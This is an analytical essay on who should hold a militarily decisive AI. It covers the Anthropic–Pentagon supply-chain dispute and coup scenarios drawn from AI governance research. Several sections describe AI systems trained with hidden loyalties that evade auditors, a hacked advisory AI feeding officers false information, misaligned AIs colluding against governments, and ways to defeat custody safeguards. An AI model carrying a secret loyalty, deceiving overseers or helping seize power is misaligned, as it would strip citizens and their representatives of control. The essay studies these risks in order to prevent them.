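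Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, and the wording of the statutes largely explains why the results differ. One statute, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Judge Lin suspended the designation under that statute in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that openly refusing to accept contract terms is not sabotage, and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it due process.

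Lin also found that the department had skipped safeguards required by law or by its own rules. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did so instead, while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth had to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. These procedures are routine, but Congress relies on them to learn what the department is doing. If the department can skip them in a public dispute, it might also skip them with a secret AI command.

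The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld this designation by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review, the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude as manipulation because the company had used that training to build in restrictions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter.

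By then the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed copy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests. In one known incident in 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

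The second designation is still in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*), so the department can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defence work. The September ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. The company asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

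Lin cites press reports from April that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Department of Defense, had meanwhile begun deploying Mythos, a newer model that Anthropic was offering to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Those reports predate the September ruling and do not establish that the agency still uses the model. Lin found the government's interest in Mythos inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

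In Feaver's model, civilians find it hard to punish an agent they depend on. The US government did punish Anthropic, which expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. But the government kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat and, if the reports are right, began using Anthropic's best model for cyber defence. The temptation to overlook misconduct would be much greater if only one supplier could provide a decisive AI.

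### Who may set limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He has a good democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Under Feaver's principle that civilians have the right to be wrong, a president would also be entitled to trust an unreliable machine. In practice, a commander under attack might not have time to ask Anthropic for an exception to either restriction. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get one.

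Anthropic based its case on its knowledge of its own product. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei had told the department that the company did not object. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

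That offer is a good answer to the charge of a veto, because a supplier who leaves does not stop the customer from buying elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other vendors. But the answer works only while comparable alternatives exist. If only one company had a decisive AI, its refusal would determine what the state could do, and Hegseth's complaint would be justified. The government might then compel the company to hand over the system. A president who wanted it for an unlawful purpose could try to use the same power.

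The judges in both cases left the department free to choose its suppliers. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, citing its reluctance to manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Courts may be just as reluctant to intervene in the use of a decisive AI during a war.

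The September ruling could also discourage developers from training models to refuse unlawful orders. National Law Review suggests that the government could now use the statute against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it wants. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar point in its petition. If a developer trained a model to refuse to interfere with an election, the department could argue that the model might also refuse a task the department considered authorised, and exclude it. A company that wanted defence contracts would then have a reason to leave such refusals out.

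Everyone who led the dispute was a civilian. Hegseth and Michael are political appointees, and no general is publicly known to have taken part in the decision. The dispute therefore provides no evidence about whether officers would defy elected leaders. It is more relevant to whether people would obey unlawful orders, because both restricted uses could replace people who might object, such as analysts who read private messages or soldiers who decide whether to fire. However, the department demanded the right to every lawful use and did not announce plans for either restricted use.

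### The civilians in charge

Cameron Stanley heads the Pentagon office that supports Maven and GenAI.mil. He used to run Project Maven and later worked for Amazon Web Services, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Stanley reports to Michael, who reports to Hegseth. Congress would question these officials if it wanted to know which models the military has.

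The department put Stanley's office under Michael's in August 2025. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* quotes an official saying the change would bring AI to the battlefield faster without adding layers of review. Many of the office's senior leaders and technical staff had left since the start of Trump's second term. Michael now oversees the purchase and use of AI, and he also wrote the risk assessment of Anthropic. When one official has all these roles, fewer people inside the department can raise Feaver's "fire alarms".

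On 13 November 2026 the department renamed Stanley's office from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to the Super Intelligence Office. Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Under Marine Corps guidance described in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI. The office's programmes continue as before, and its new name is not evidence that the Pentagon has a superhuman system.

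The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is a policy task force with no known troops or models. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes his background in corporate law and financial regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Michael as one of three vice chairs, along with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management. Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are members. Trump also said the group would reach out to consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

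The task force has 120 days to report, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Its reported subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a requirement could reveal the theft of model weights, which an inventory would miss. The report will go to Trump and his chief of staff. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the initiative for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

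### Autonomous Warfare Command

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command comes closest to the general's command in form, though not in what it would control. Hegseth announced it at the Quantico Marine base on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer will lead it, and it will build autonomous and robotic systems and provide them to the rest of the military (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). It would be the twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026).

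Hegseth justified the Autonomous Warfare Command mainly as a way to fix a military purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Each armed service will form its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Former Pentagon official Owen West and a senior enlisted Navy SEAL are to guide the project in its first year.

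The president has to establish a combatant command, as Trump did with Space Command, but Hegseth said he was announcing this one "at my direction". His speech could not legally create the command, and it is unclear whether Trump has signed the necessary order.

Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the command will have "service-like authorities". If that means the command can buy equipment and train forces itself, it may need legislation, because Congress gave such powers to Special Operations Command and Cyber Command by statute. Congress could attach conditions to that legislation.

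Nothing announced so far would give the new command custody of the general-purpose models, which remain the responsibility of Stanley's civilian office. That separation could disappear gradually without anyone deciding to end it. Drones that plan their own missions may need a powerful model, and the officers responsible for them would have a plausible reason to ask for a copy. The Atomic Energy Commission lost custody of the bombs through a series of similar requests.

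### The law on military AI

American law and policy on military AI mostly concern weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. Keeping people in that process preserves some chance that one of them will question an order. But the provision is a statement of policy with no penalty attached, and it covers only nuclear weapons.

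For other weapons, the main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the military uses them. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military urgently needs a weapon. Because the directive is department policy, a secretary can rewrite it, although Congress has required the department to report changes.

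The directive, the best-known American policy on autonomous force, expressly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. It would therefore largely not cover the general's AI system, which controls computer networks. Software that could cut off three states might not need either of the two rounds of senior review that a drone capable of killing a few people might need.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, Congress ordered the department to set up a steering committee on future AI systems, including ones that could match or exceed human abilities. The committee can recommend policy but does not decide who may use such a system.

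Under an "any lawful use" contract, general laws are the only limits on what the department may do with a model. The Posse Comitatus Act, for instance, restricts the use of federal troops to enforce civilian law, and the Constitution limits searches. The executive's own lawyers interpret these laws first, and a court may not hear the case until much later.

### How near current systems are to decisive AI

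On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model that could do this reliably would have part of what the general's system needs, so the classification is some public evidence of how close AI has come.

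It would still be far from decisive. Breaking into many systems is easier than controlling all of a country's networks at once while their owners disconnect and repair them. Defenders can also use powerful models. Astra runs in data centres that troops or police could enter, and it cannot arrest anyone or hold a building. The designation is OpenAI's own judgement, not a record of what the model achieved against a determined opponent. OpenAI limits the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

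No publicly known system comes close to being decisive. It is harder to say how long this will last. OpenAI first treated a model as High, the level below Critical, in February 2026, and put Astra at Critical about seven months later. That is fast, but the levels measure the danger of a cyberattack, so they can't predict when an AI could defeat an army.

Secrecy makes all these judgements less certain. The public would probably not know if the military had a more capable version of a commercial model, or if its engineers had removed a model's refusals. Outsiders also cannot see the standing instructions for models on classified networks or the legal advice about their use. Even a member of Congress with the right clearance would need to know what to ask for.

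The public knows as much as it does about Claude Gov because Anthropic refused a contract clause allowing "any lawful use" and went to court. A company that accepted the clause would have had no reason to sue, so outsiders probably know least about the models with the fewest restrictions.

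## Scenario analysis: arguments for and against military custody

No known AI system is decisive, so people who disagree about who should hold one argue mostly from scenarios. A scenario can show that each step on a path to a coup follows from the last, but not how likely that path is. The same limit applies to scenarios in which military custody keeps the country safe.

### The case for state control

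Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for state control in "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He compares leaving superintelligence to a San Francisco startup with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He thinks the head of a private company with such a system could overthrow the government. The company's employees might not be able to stop the coup, because AI would already be doing most of their work. Democracies have long held that elected governments should control the military, so Aschenbrenner considers it more radical to leave such power with chief executives than to take it from them.

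Aschenbrenner's strongest argument is that the state's institutions have a record of restraining the American military, which could already seize power if it wanted to but never has. He credits courts, laws and norms, including the norm that generals refuse illegal orders. The special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023; he returned within days. The United States also doesn't let companies have nuclear arsenals as a check on the government's.

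State control could also protect the model weights from theft. Aschenbrenner doubts that any company could withstand Chinese intelligence if the weights became its main target. A government could vet the researchers, make them work in secure rooms and guard the data centres. Harris and Harris (2025) develop this argument in *America's Superintelligence Project*, which draws on a year of research and more than 100 interviews. They conclude that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside. Outsiders can't fully check the claim, because many of the sources are anonymous and parts of the text are blacked out. But the report also cites public cases, such as a former Google engineer who took AI secrets to Chinese firms.

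Private custody also raises the question of who gave a company the right to hold such power. In *Gods and demons*, written for Open Forum after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues that a democratic state exists to serve all its people and answers to them, whereas a company exists mainly to compete in a market. He quotes Altman himself as saying he had long thought it might be better if the government built the most advanced AI. Company boards may be a weak substitute for voters. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that "the function of the Board is to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed.

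Support for state control also comes from the left. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs must not keep. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he proposes giving the owners "$20 and bus fare". He also objects to the industry embedding itself in the "Security State", so he is unlikely to support military custody.

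Opponents of state control question whether there will be a single system to take over. The essay *an ai manhattan project is not inevitable* argues, in reply to Aschenbrenner, that advanced AI may be "intelligence on tap", which thousands of businesses combine with their own tools. The government could then protect its military uses without controlling the whole industry. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control, always with much the same argument. If these critics are right about the technology, no one will hold a decisive AI. But their argument gives little reason to leave such a system under a company's control if one company does build it.

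### From state control to military custody

Aschenbrenner expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily and to work with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He doesn't ask for a uniformed command. Congress would fund the project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. Wroe wants new partnerships between companies and governments.

The armed forces have a good claim to custody. They already have guarded sites, cleared staff and long experience of keeping dangerous weapons. Their chain of command is set out in law, and a court-martial can punish those who misuse what they hold. A new civilian agency would have to build most of this from nothing. The Atomic Energy Commission tried to do so and ended up relying on soldiers. Officers also swear an oath to the Constitution rather than to the president, and they have a long habit of obeying civilians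 they did not vote for.

Even Tom Davidson, a leading critic of concentrated control over AI, accepts much of this. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he describes American military personnel as "very, very opposed to breaking the law". He thinks they would give little help to a president attempting a coup. If the general's officers share this attitude, the system may be safer with them than with a company's engineers, who have sworn no oath and could be dismissed for objecting.

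Supporters of state control also see that its main weakness is the power it could give a few people. Aschenbrenner writes that a government project is inevitable but may not be a good one, and he leaves open how the checks on it would work. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee who happened to oversee the project might have more power than any leader in history. Good security increases this risk because it requires the group in control to stay small.

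Harris and Harris suggest learning from the nuclear chain of command. But they note that people who operate nuclear weapons choose little more than where to aim and whether to launch, whereas the user of an AI system can ask it for almost anything. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the heads of AI companies, who decide alone whether to release a model that might harm millions, with a president who can launch nuclear weapons alone. Copying the nuclear arrangement would also leave the decision to release a model with one person, though that person would be an elected leader instead of an executive.

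### Three ways to do without other people

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed argument on the other side in their 2025 Forethought study of AI-enabled coups. They observe that even dictators need enough soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and that any of these people can refuse. They describe how AI far more capable than today's could free a leader from that need.

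Military AI could be built to be openly loyal to a single leader. In one scenario, a government under threat from a rival state buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander in chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders. This can happen even if nobody is planning a coup when the robots are introduced.

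Today, soldiers could refuse such orders, and lawyers, procurement officials and engineers could insist before robots are deployed that the law come first. AI would remove the soldiers' check only if it could do their jobs. To overcome the others' objections, the leader would need enough authority, or a frightening enough crisis, to rush the robots into service. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that current law might allow the military to program robots simply to obey the commander in chief.

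The loyalty could also be secret. An executive at an AI company might order the AI systems that do its research to train the next model to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successor, until one passed the military's tests and ran its weapons. Researchers have already built models that hide their goals, but according to Forethought this deception is basic and easy to discover. Creating a secret loyalty also takes a lot of technical work, so the executive would need engineers, any of whom could expose him. The plan would succeed only if AI could do the engineers' work and the company's tools for hiding a loyalty were better than the auditors' tools for finding it.

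Military custody offers little protection if someone trained a hidden loyalty into the model before delivery, because the model would already serve someone else when the military began guarding the data centre.

The remaining danger is that a few people keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. The number of leading AI developers could shrink as costs rise, or because the government merges them. Within each developer, fewer people might have full access as models become more dangerous and researchers lose their jobs to AI. Today, employees often use the best models before the public does, and rival developers have models nearly as good. Both groups would notice a grab for power and could resist it. They could no longer do so if one project had a long lead and only its leaders could use its best system.

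Military custody affects exclusive access more directly than it affects the other two dangers. Armed forces are good at restricting secrets to people who need to know them, which is why supporters trust them to keep the weights from China. But the same restrictions could leave Congress, other agencies and most of the military without a comparable system, or even unaware of what the general's system could do.

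The study combines all three dangers in a story about a government project led by a fictional scientist, Nathan Reeves. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him and has them make every later model secretly loyal to him. Soon the military's drones, tanks and communications depend on these models. When the president escalates a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House. The government owned the project throughout and had good reasons for starting it.

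### The commander's path

Suppose the general decides to use her AI system against the elected government. The table sets out the steps she would have to complete.

| Step | Premise | Who can stop her now | What would have to be true for AI to remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| She turns the system to her own ends | A few officers control access | Her deputy, operators, lawyers and contractors | The system runs without them, and nobody outside sees its records |
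| She gets other forces to stand aside | Officers back the side they expect to win | Commanders who can consult one another | They depend on advice or networks that she controls |
| She overpowers the government | She has enough force nearby | Soldiers, police and guards | Autonomous weapons do their work, and she commands or hacks them |
| She stays in power | The country keeps functioning | Civil servants, workers and taxpayers | AI does enough of their work and supplies enough revenue |

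A Forethought scenario shows how she might get other forces to stand aside without using robots. Most of the military asks the same AI system for strategic advice. A handful of officers with access to advanced cyber tools hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Those officers then take over key buildings, and nobody seriously resists. The message works like the false radio broadcasts of older coups, but it is more convincing because each officer receives it as private advice from a source he trusts.

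Davidson suggests in the AXRP interview that a plotter could seize power with the secret loyalty of only 10 percent of a military's AI systems if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Designers might tell military AI systems to stay out of any dispute over who is lawfully in charge. If every system followed this rule, nobody could use them to seize power, but if a few were secretly loyal to a plotter, the rule would keep the rest from stopping them.

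Officers who take power have often found it difficult to keep. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave power back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation such a government needs. The general would then have to run hospitals, farms and power stations with machines, which takes far more than skill at hacking. With present technology, this final step is the weakest part of her path.

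### The president's path

A president who wants to stay in office unlawfully begins with more authority than any general.

| Step | Premise | Who can stop him now | What would have to be true for AI to remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| He makes the AI command obey him alone | He is commander in chief | Congress, developers, defence officials and officers | He deploys it in a crisis, or replaces everyone who objects |
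| He weakens his opponents | The state has legal powers it rarely uses | Officials who refuse, delay or leak, and judges | AI does the surveillance and prepares the prosecutions |
| He declares an emergency | People believe in the threat | Intelligence analysts, journalists and legislators | They can't check the evidence without his system |
| He overrides Congress and the courts | Someone enforces his orders | Soldiers and police loyal to the constitution | Machines enforce them, or the AI command disables all resistance |

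In Forethought's version, the president puts all frontier AI under a new agency in the name of national security and keeps the best system for himself. That system helps his party win landslide victories. He prosecutes opponents selectively, then secretly launches a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and takes emergency powers. Eventually he can dissolve the legislature with little opposition.

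Cheap AI labour matters even in the early stages, because governments often have powers they don't fully use for lack of staff. A president with thousands of AI lawyers and investigators could, for example, examine the tax returns of every opposition donor without having to persuade any official that this was a proper use of their time, and each investigation might be legal on its own.

The president's path seems easier than the general's. She has to deceive or defy her superiors from the beginning, while the president has no superior in the chain of command and may not break any law until late in the process. Davidson thinks established democracies have resisted military coups well but have been less able to resist leaders who gradually remove the limits on their own power. His main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that many regarded as authoritarian by 2020.

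If the general and her officers take their oath to the Constitution seriously, they may stop the president. He would then have good reason to want an AI system that needs fewer officers.

Either path takes several steps, but that does not necessarily make it improbable, because the steps are not independent. One system might be able to plan the campaign, fake the evidence and disable the resistance, and if it could do the hardest of these, it could probably do the rest. The overall chance of success could then be close to that of the hardest step alone. By comparison, if four steps were independent and each had an even chance of success, all four would succeed about 6 percent of the time. Nobody has the data to choose between these estimates.

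### A race to superintelligence

Supporters of state control usually stress the danger that China will build superintelligence first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against them from their own assumptions. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. But a system that could defeat any foreign military could also defeat any force at home, so the few people in control of it, whether in a company or in the national security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup "far more likely".

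A race would increase the danger because the government would build the system quickly, secretly and without public debate. The United States might beat an authoritarian rival but lose its own democracy in the process. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the kind of dominance they had when the Soviet Union fell. Katzke and Futerman call this vision a mirage in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, a shorter version of their argument published in AI Frontiers.

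An advantage abroad doesn't always give its holder power at home, as the coups in nuclear states showed. As Aschenbrenner points out, the American military already has overwhelming force at home. Soldiers' unwillingness to use that force protects the government. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore also depends on the claims that the system could act precisely enough to be useful at home and that it would need few people to run it. Forethought's study provides the argument for the second claim.

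Katzke and Futerman also deny that a race is inevitable. In their model, two states each get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state believes that its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1. The state therefore does better by holding back whenever *q* is above one in nine.

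The result depends heavily on the invented payoffs. If winning alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would do better by racing, whatever its rival did. Harris and Harris seem closer to that view. They argue that a superintelligence under the Chinese Communist Party would have no democratic checks, while an American project could have some. But they agree that the checks must be in place before the system is, and a race leaves less time to build them.

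### Robots, soldiers and hacked weapons

An AI system in a data centre can't arrest a senator or guard a television station. Forethought accepts that its most novel scenarios need machines that can do such things, but argues that a plotter would not need to automate the whole military. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed in barracks. A plotter with far better cyber tools than anyone else might also hack autonomous weapons that the military had already deployed, especially if one AI developer had designed most of them and they shared the same flaws.

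A plotter could also build a new force in secret. Today this would take many people a long time, and someone would notice. The study describes a scenario in which AI-run factories produce drones with no human workers to raise the alarm. Complete secrecy still seems hard. Everyone whom Harris and Harris asked agreed that a large AI project would use too much energy to hide from foreign adversaries. A drone factory would also need raw materials, power and transport. But outsiders might see the factory and believe its owner's explanation of its purpose.

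The practical question is how soon machines could replace soldiers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 with mass production. According to the same study, robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Until then, a general with a merely powerful cyber system could do great damage but would still need soldiers to hold what she had taken. A president might need fewer soldiers, because officials and police already obey him by default.

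### Rivals with comparable systems

A plotter would have a much smaller advantage if other agencies and companies had AI systems nearly as good. Those organizations could expose false evidence, repair networks and help Congress understand what was happening. Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that three leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are within a few months of each other in capabilities.

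If AI takes over AI research, each improvement could speed up the next, a process known as an intelligence explosion. A company three months ahead could then end up with a far better system than anyone else. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson puts the chance of such an explosion within five years at "perhaps around" 50 percent. This is one researcher's judgement about the technology, not an estimate of the chance of a coup.

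Progress might instead stay gradual. Katzke and Futerman argue that knowledge would then spread and rivals would keep up, so nobody would gain a decisive advantage. In that case, the strongest arguments both for and against military custody would be much weaker.

The form of custody also affects how many rival models exist. If the armed forces held one advanced model among several, the others could help check it. But Aschenbrenner expects the government to merge the leading labs, which would remove those rivals. Forethought objects that with a single project, nobody else would know enough to audit its models, and the whole government would depend on one supplier. It concedes that a single project might be more secure and could more easily take care over safety. Even sharing the model might not be a sufficient check if one command had most of the computers, because that command could run many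 more copies.

### An AI that might not obey

Both paths depend on the AI doing what the plotter wants. It might not, because developers can't yet be sure that a very capable model has the goals they meant to give it. This uncertainty might deter plotters.

Forethought replies that the danger exists whether or not training works. If it works, someone can train the system to serve one person. If it fails and nobody notices, the system might help with a coup and then take power from the person who used it. Only an obviously unreliable system would be likely to discourage a plotter. Harris and Harris add that a very persuasive AI might talk its operators into things they would not normally do, so a loyal general could become dangerous without intending to.

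Placing AI in rival militaries would not necessarily keep it in check either. Cotra considers a case in which the American and Chinese armed forces both depend on AI systems with the wrong goals. The systems might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed from each other.

A well-trained system might refuse to help with a coup, as many officers would. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence compatible with democracy would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. If nothing could effectively limit its power, they write, the best outcome might be "enlightened despotism". Forethought supports training AI to follow the law but doubts that the law will always be clear. In the example, the system would have to choose between the president's view of the law and that of the leaders of Congress. The president could also use AI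 to write the justification most likely to persuade the system. If designers made the system defer to a committee of judges instead, the judges could use it to take power.

Military users may not want a machine to judge orders at all. According to Forethought, today's military AI systems only follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law.

Plotters also take less risk when they approach an AI system than when they approach a person. A general who asks her deputy to join a coup risks that the deputy will report her. If she consults the AI system in private, she risks being reported only if someone else sees the records.

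### Cyber models and the size of a conspiracy

The argument became more concrete in spring 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. People who work on AI governance began to debate whether such models reduce the number of people needed for a coup.

One argument is that a plot that once needed many skilled hackers might now need only a few people and a model. The plotters would not have to defeat the army if they could disable the right networks during a disputed election or another crisis. A smaller group also has fewer people who might report the plot. If each participant had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so would be about 92 percent with 50 participants and about 14 percent with three.

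Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic gave early access to companies that maintain important software and infrastructure, such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Cotra compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. A plotter would therefore need access to a new model, and would gain the greatest advantage from it before defenders finished their repairs.

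The calculation also covers only the disruption. To take over the government, three people who had shut down a telephone network would still need others to enforce their orders. Forethought's scenario of hacked robot armies requires large numbers of autonomous weapons, which no military is known to have. Mythos makes it more plausible that a small group could create chaos at a critical moment, but it is much weaker evidence that the group could then rule. Chaos alone might be enough, however, for a sitting president who wanted a pretext for emergency powers.

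In the restricted release, Anthropic, a private company, decided under its own rules who could defend themselves with one of the most powerful cyber tools available. Supporters of state control can fairly object that nobody elected Anthropic to make that choice. But if only the armed forces had held the tool, a general or a president would have made the choice, possibly in secret, and might have denied access to Congress and the states.

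### When each case is stronger

Military custody is most attractive if the alternative is one company with a long lead, weak security and a chief executive whom nobody can overrule. It is safer while the system still needs many officers, because their training and oath affect what the system does. It is also safer if other agencies or companies have comparable systems, and if Congress can find out what the command is doing without relying on the president or the general.

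The case against military custody is stronger if the AI can do officers' work, because the qualities that made the military trustworthy belong to the people the AI would replace. Merging all the leading labs into one secret project would add to the danger, as would a crisis in which the president could demand a system that put his orders above the law. Civilian custody would not solve these problems, since a president could do the same through a civilian agency.

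The case for custody could also weaken after Congress approved the command. It might be sound when the general took charge, if she had two hundred officers and others controlled several rival systems. Five years later, a software upgrade might have reduced her staff to ten, and the rival systems might have fallen far behind.

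## Design analysis: dividing custody among several bodies

Military custody is safer while the general depends on many officers and other bodies have comparable AI systems, but these conditions may not last. Congress could try to compensate for losing them by designing the command so that nobody could use a decisive AI alone. No military is publicly known to have tried such a design on a frontier model, so the arguments about it rest on assumptions about how people would behave.

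### Holding, approving and auditing

If one command keeps the model weights, approves each use and checks the logs, its general can misuse the system and hide the evidence. Congress could split these tasks. A civilian agency would keep the weights, a panel of custodians would approve uses, and auditors who reported to Congress would read the logs.

Forethought recommends most parts of this arrangement, although many of its recommendations are meant for AI companies. It wants separate teams to control separate stages of a model's development, and suggests requiring several people's permission before anyone can use a version without guardrails. For large groups of autonomous weapons, it suggests that several people approve each order, that bigger changes of objective require more approvals, and that a court might veto unlawful orders.

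A panel like this guards against both dangers because neither the general nor the president could act without it. But the custodians could also block lawful orders.

A general who had the whole model could ignore a panel that gave its approval only on paper, so the model would need to be technically unusable without that approval. The agency could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five custodians. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian receives a different point elsewhere on the curve. If the curve is a parabola, any three custodians can combine their points to reconstruct it and find the key, but with suitable arithmetic, two custodians' points reveal nothing about the key.

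This protection ends once the custodians combine their shares. The computers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computers may then be able to copy the weights. A permissive action link has a similar limit, since it protects a bomb only until the people holding it receive the code. The civilian agency would therefore have to control the computers as well as the stored file.

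Audits also have gaps. Forethought suggests keeping a digital fingerprint of the weights in several safe places. This short string of characters is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters the weights, so it would expose an officer who secretly retrained the model but not one who copied it. Reviewing logs afterwards helps mainly when a plotter needs many suspicious answers from the model. In military use, a single answer might be enough for a catastrophe, so Forethought argued in 2025 that armed forces should not deploy AI systems until those systems were far more robust.

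### Several suppliers and outside scrutiny

Forethought also wants the armed forces to buy AI from several independent suppliers. If one supplier had trained a secret loyalty into its model, the others' systems might detect or resist it. Using several suppliers gives less protection against an unlawful presidential order, because the president could give the same order to all their systems. It also gives little protection if the suppliers all use one company's AI to design their products, since that company could compromise every product.

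Outsiders can help only if they know what is happening. Forethought proposes that developers tell auditors and legislators from all major parties what their systems can do and how people use them. These disclosures could expose a defiant general or a lawless president, but they are useful only if someone who receives them can act. In the example, the leaders of Congress already know about the president's order and have called it illegal, so further disclosure would add little unless a court could suspend the order.

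Forethought's other proposals have weaknesses of their own when applied to the general's command:

| Safeguard | Danger it mainly addresses | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each officer commands only a small group of autonomous weapons | Both | One operator may be enough for a system that works through networks |
| An off-switch that does not depend on the model | Defiance | Its holder could also stop lawful operations |
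| A ban on autonomous weapons firing on citizens at home | Unlawful obedience | It would not cover cutting off three states |
| AI that alerts outsiders to a request for help with a coup | Both | The command might control the network that carries the alert |
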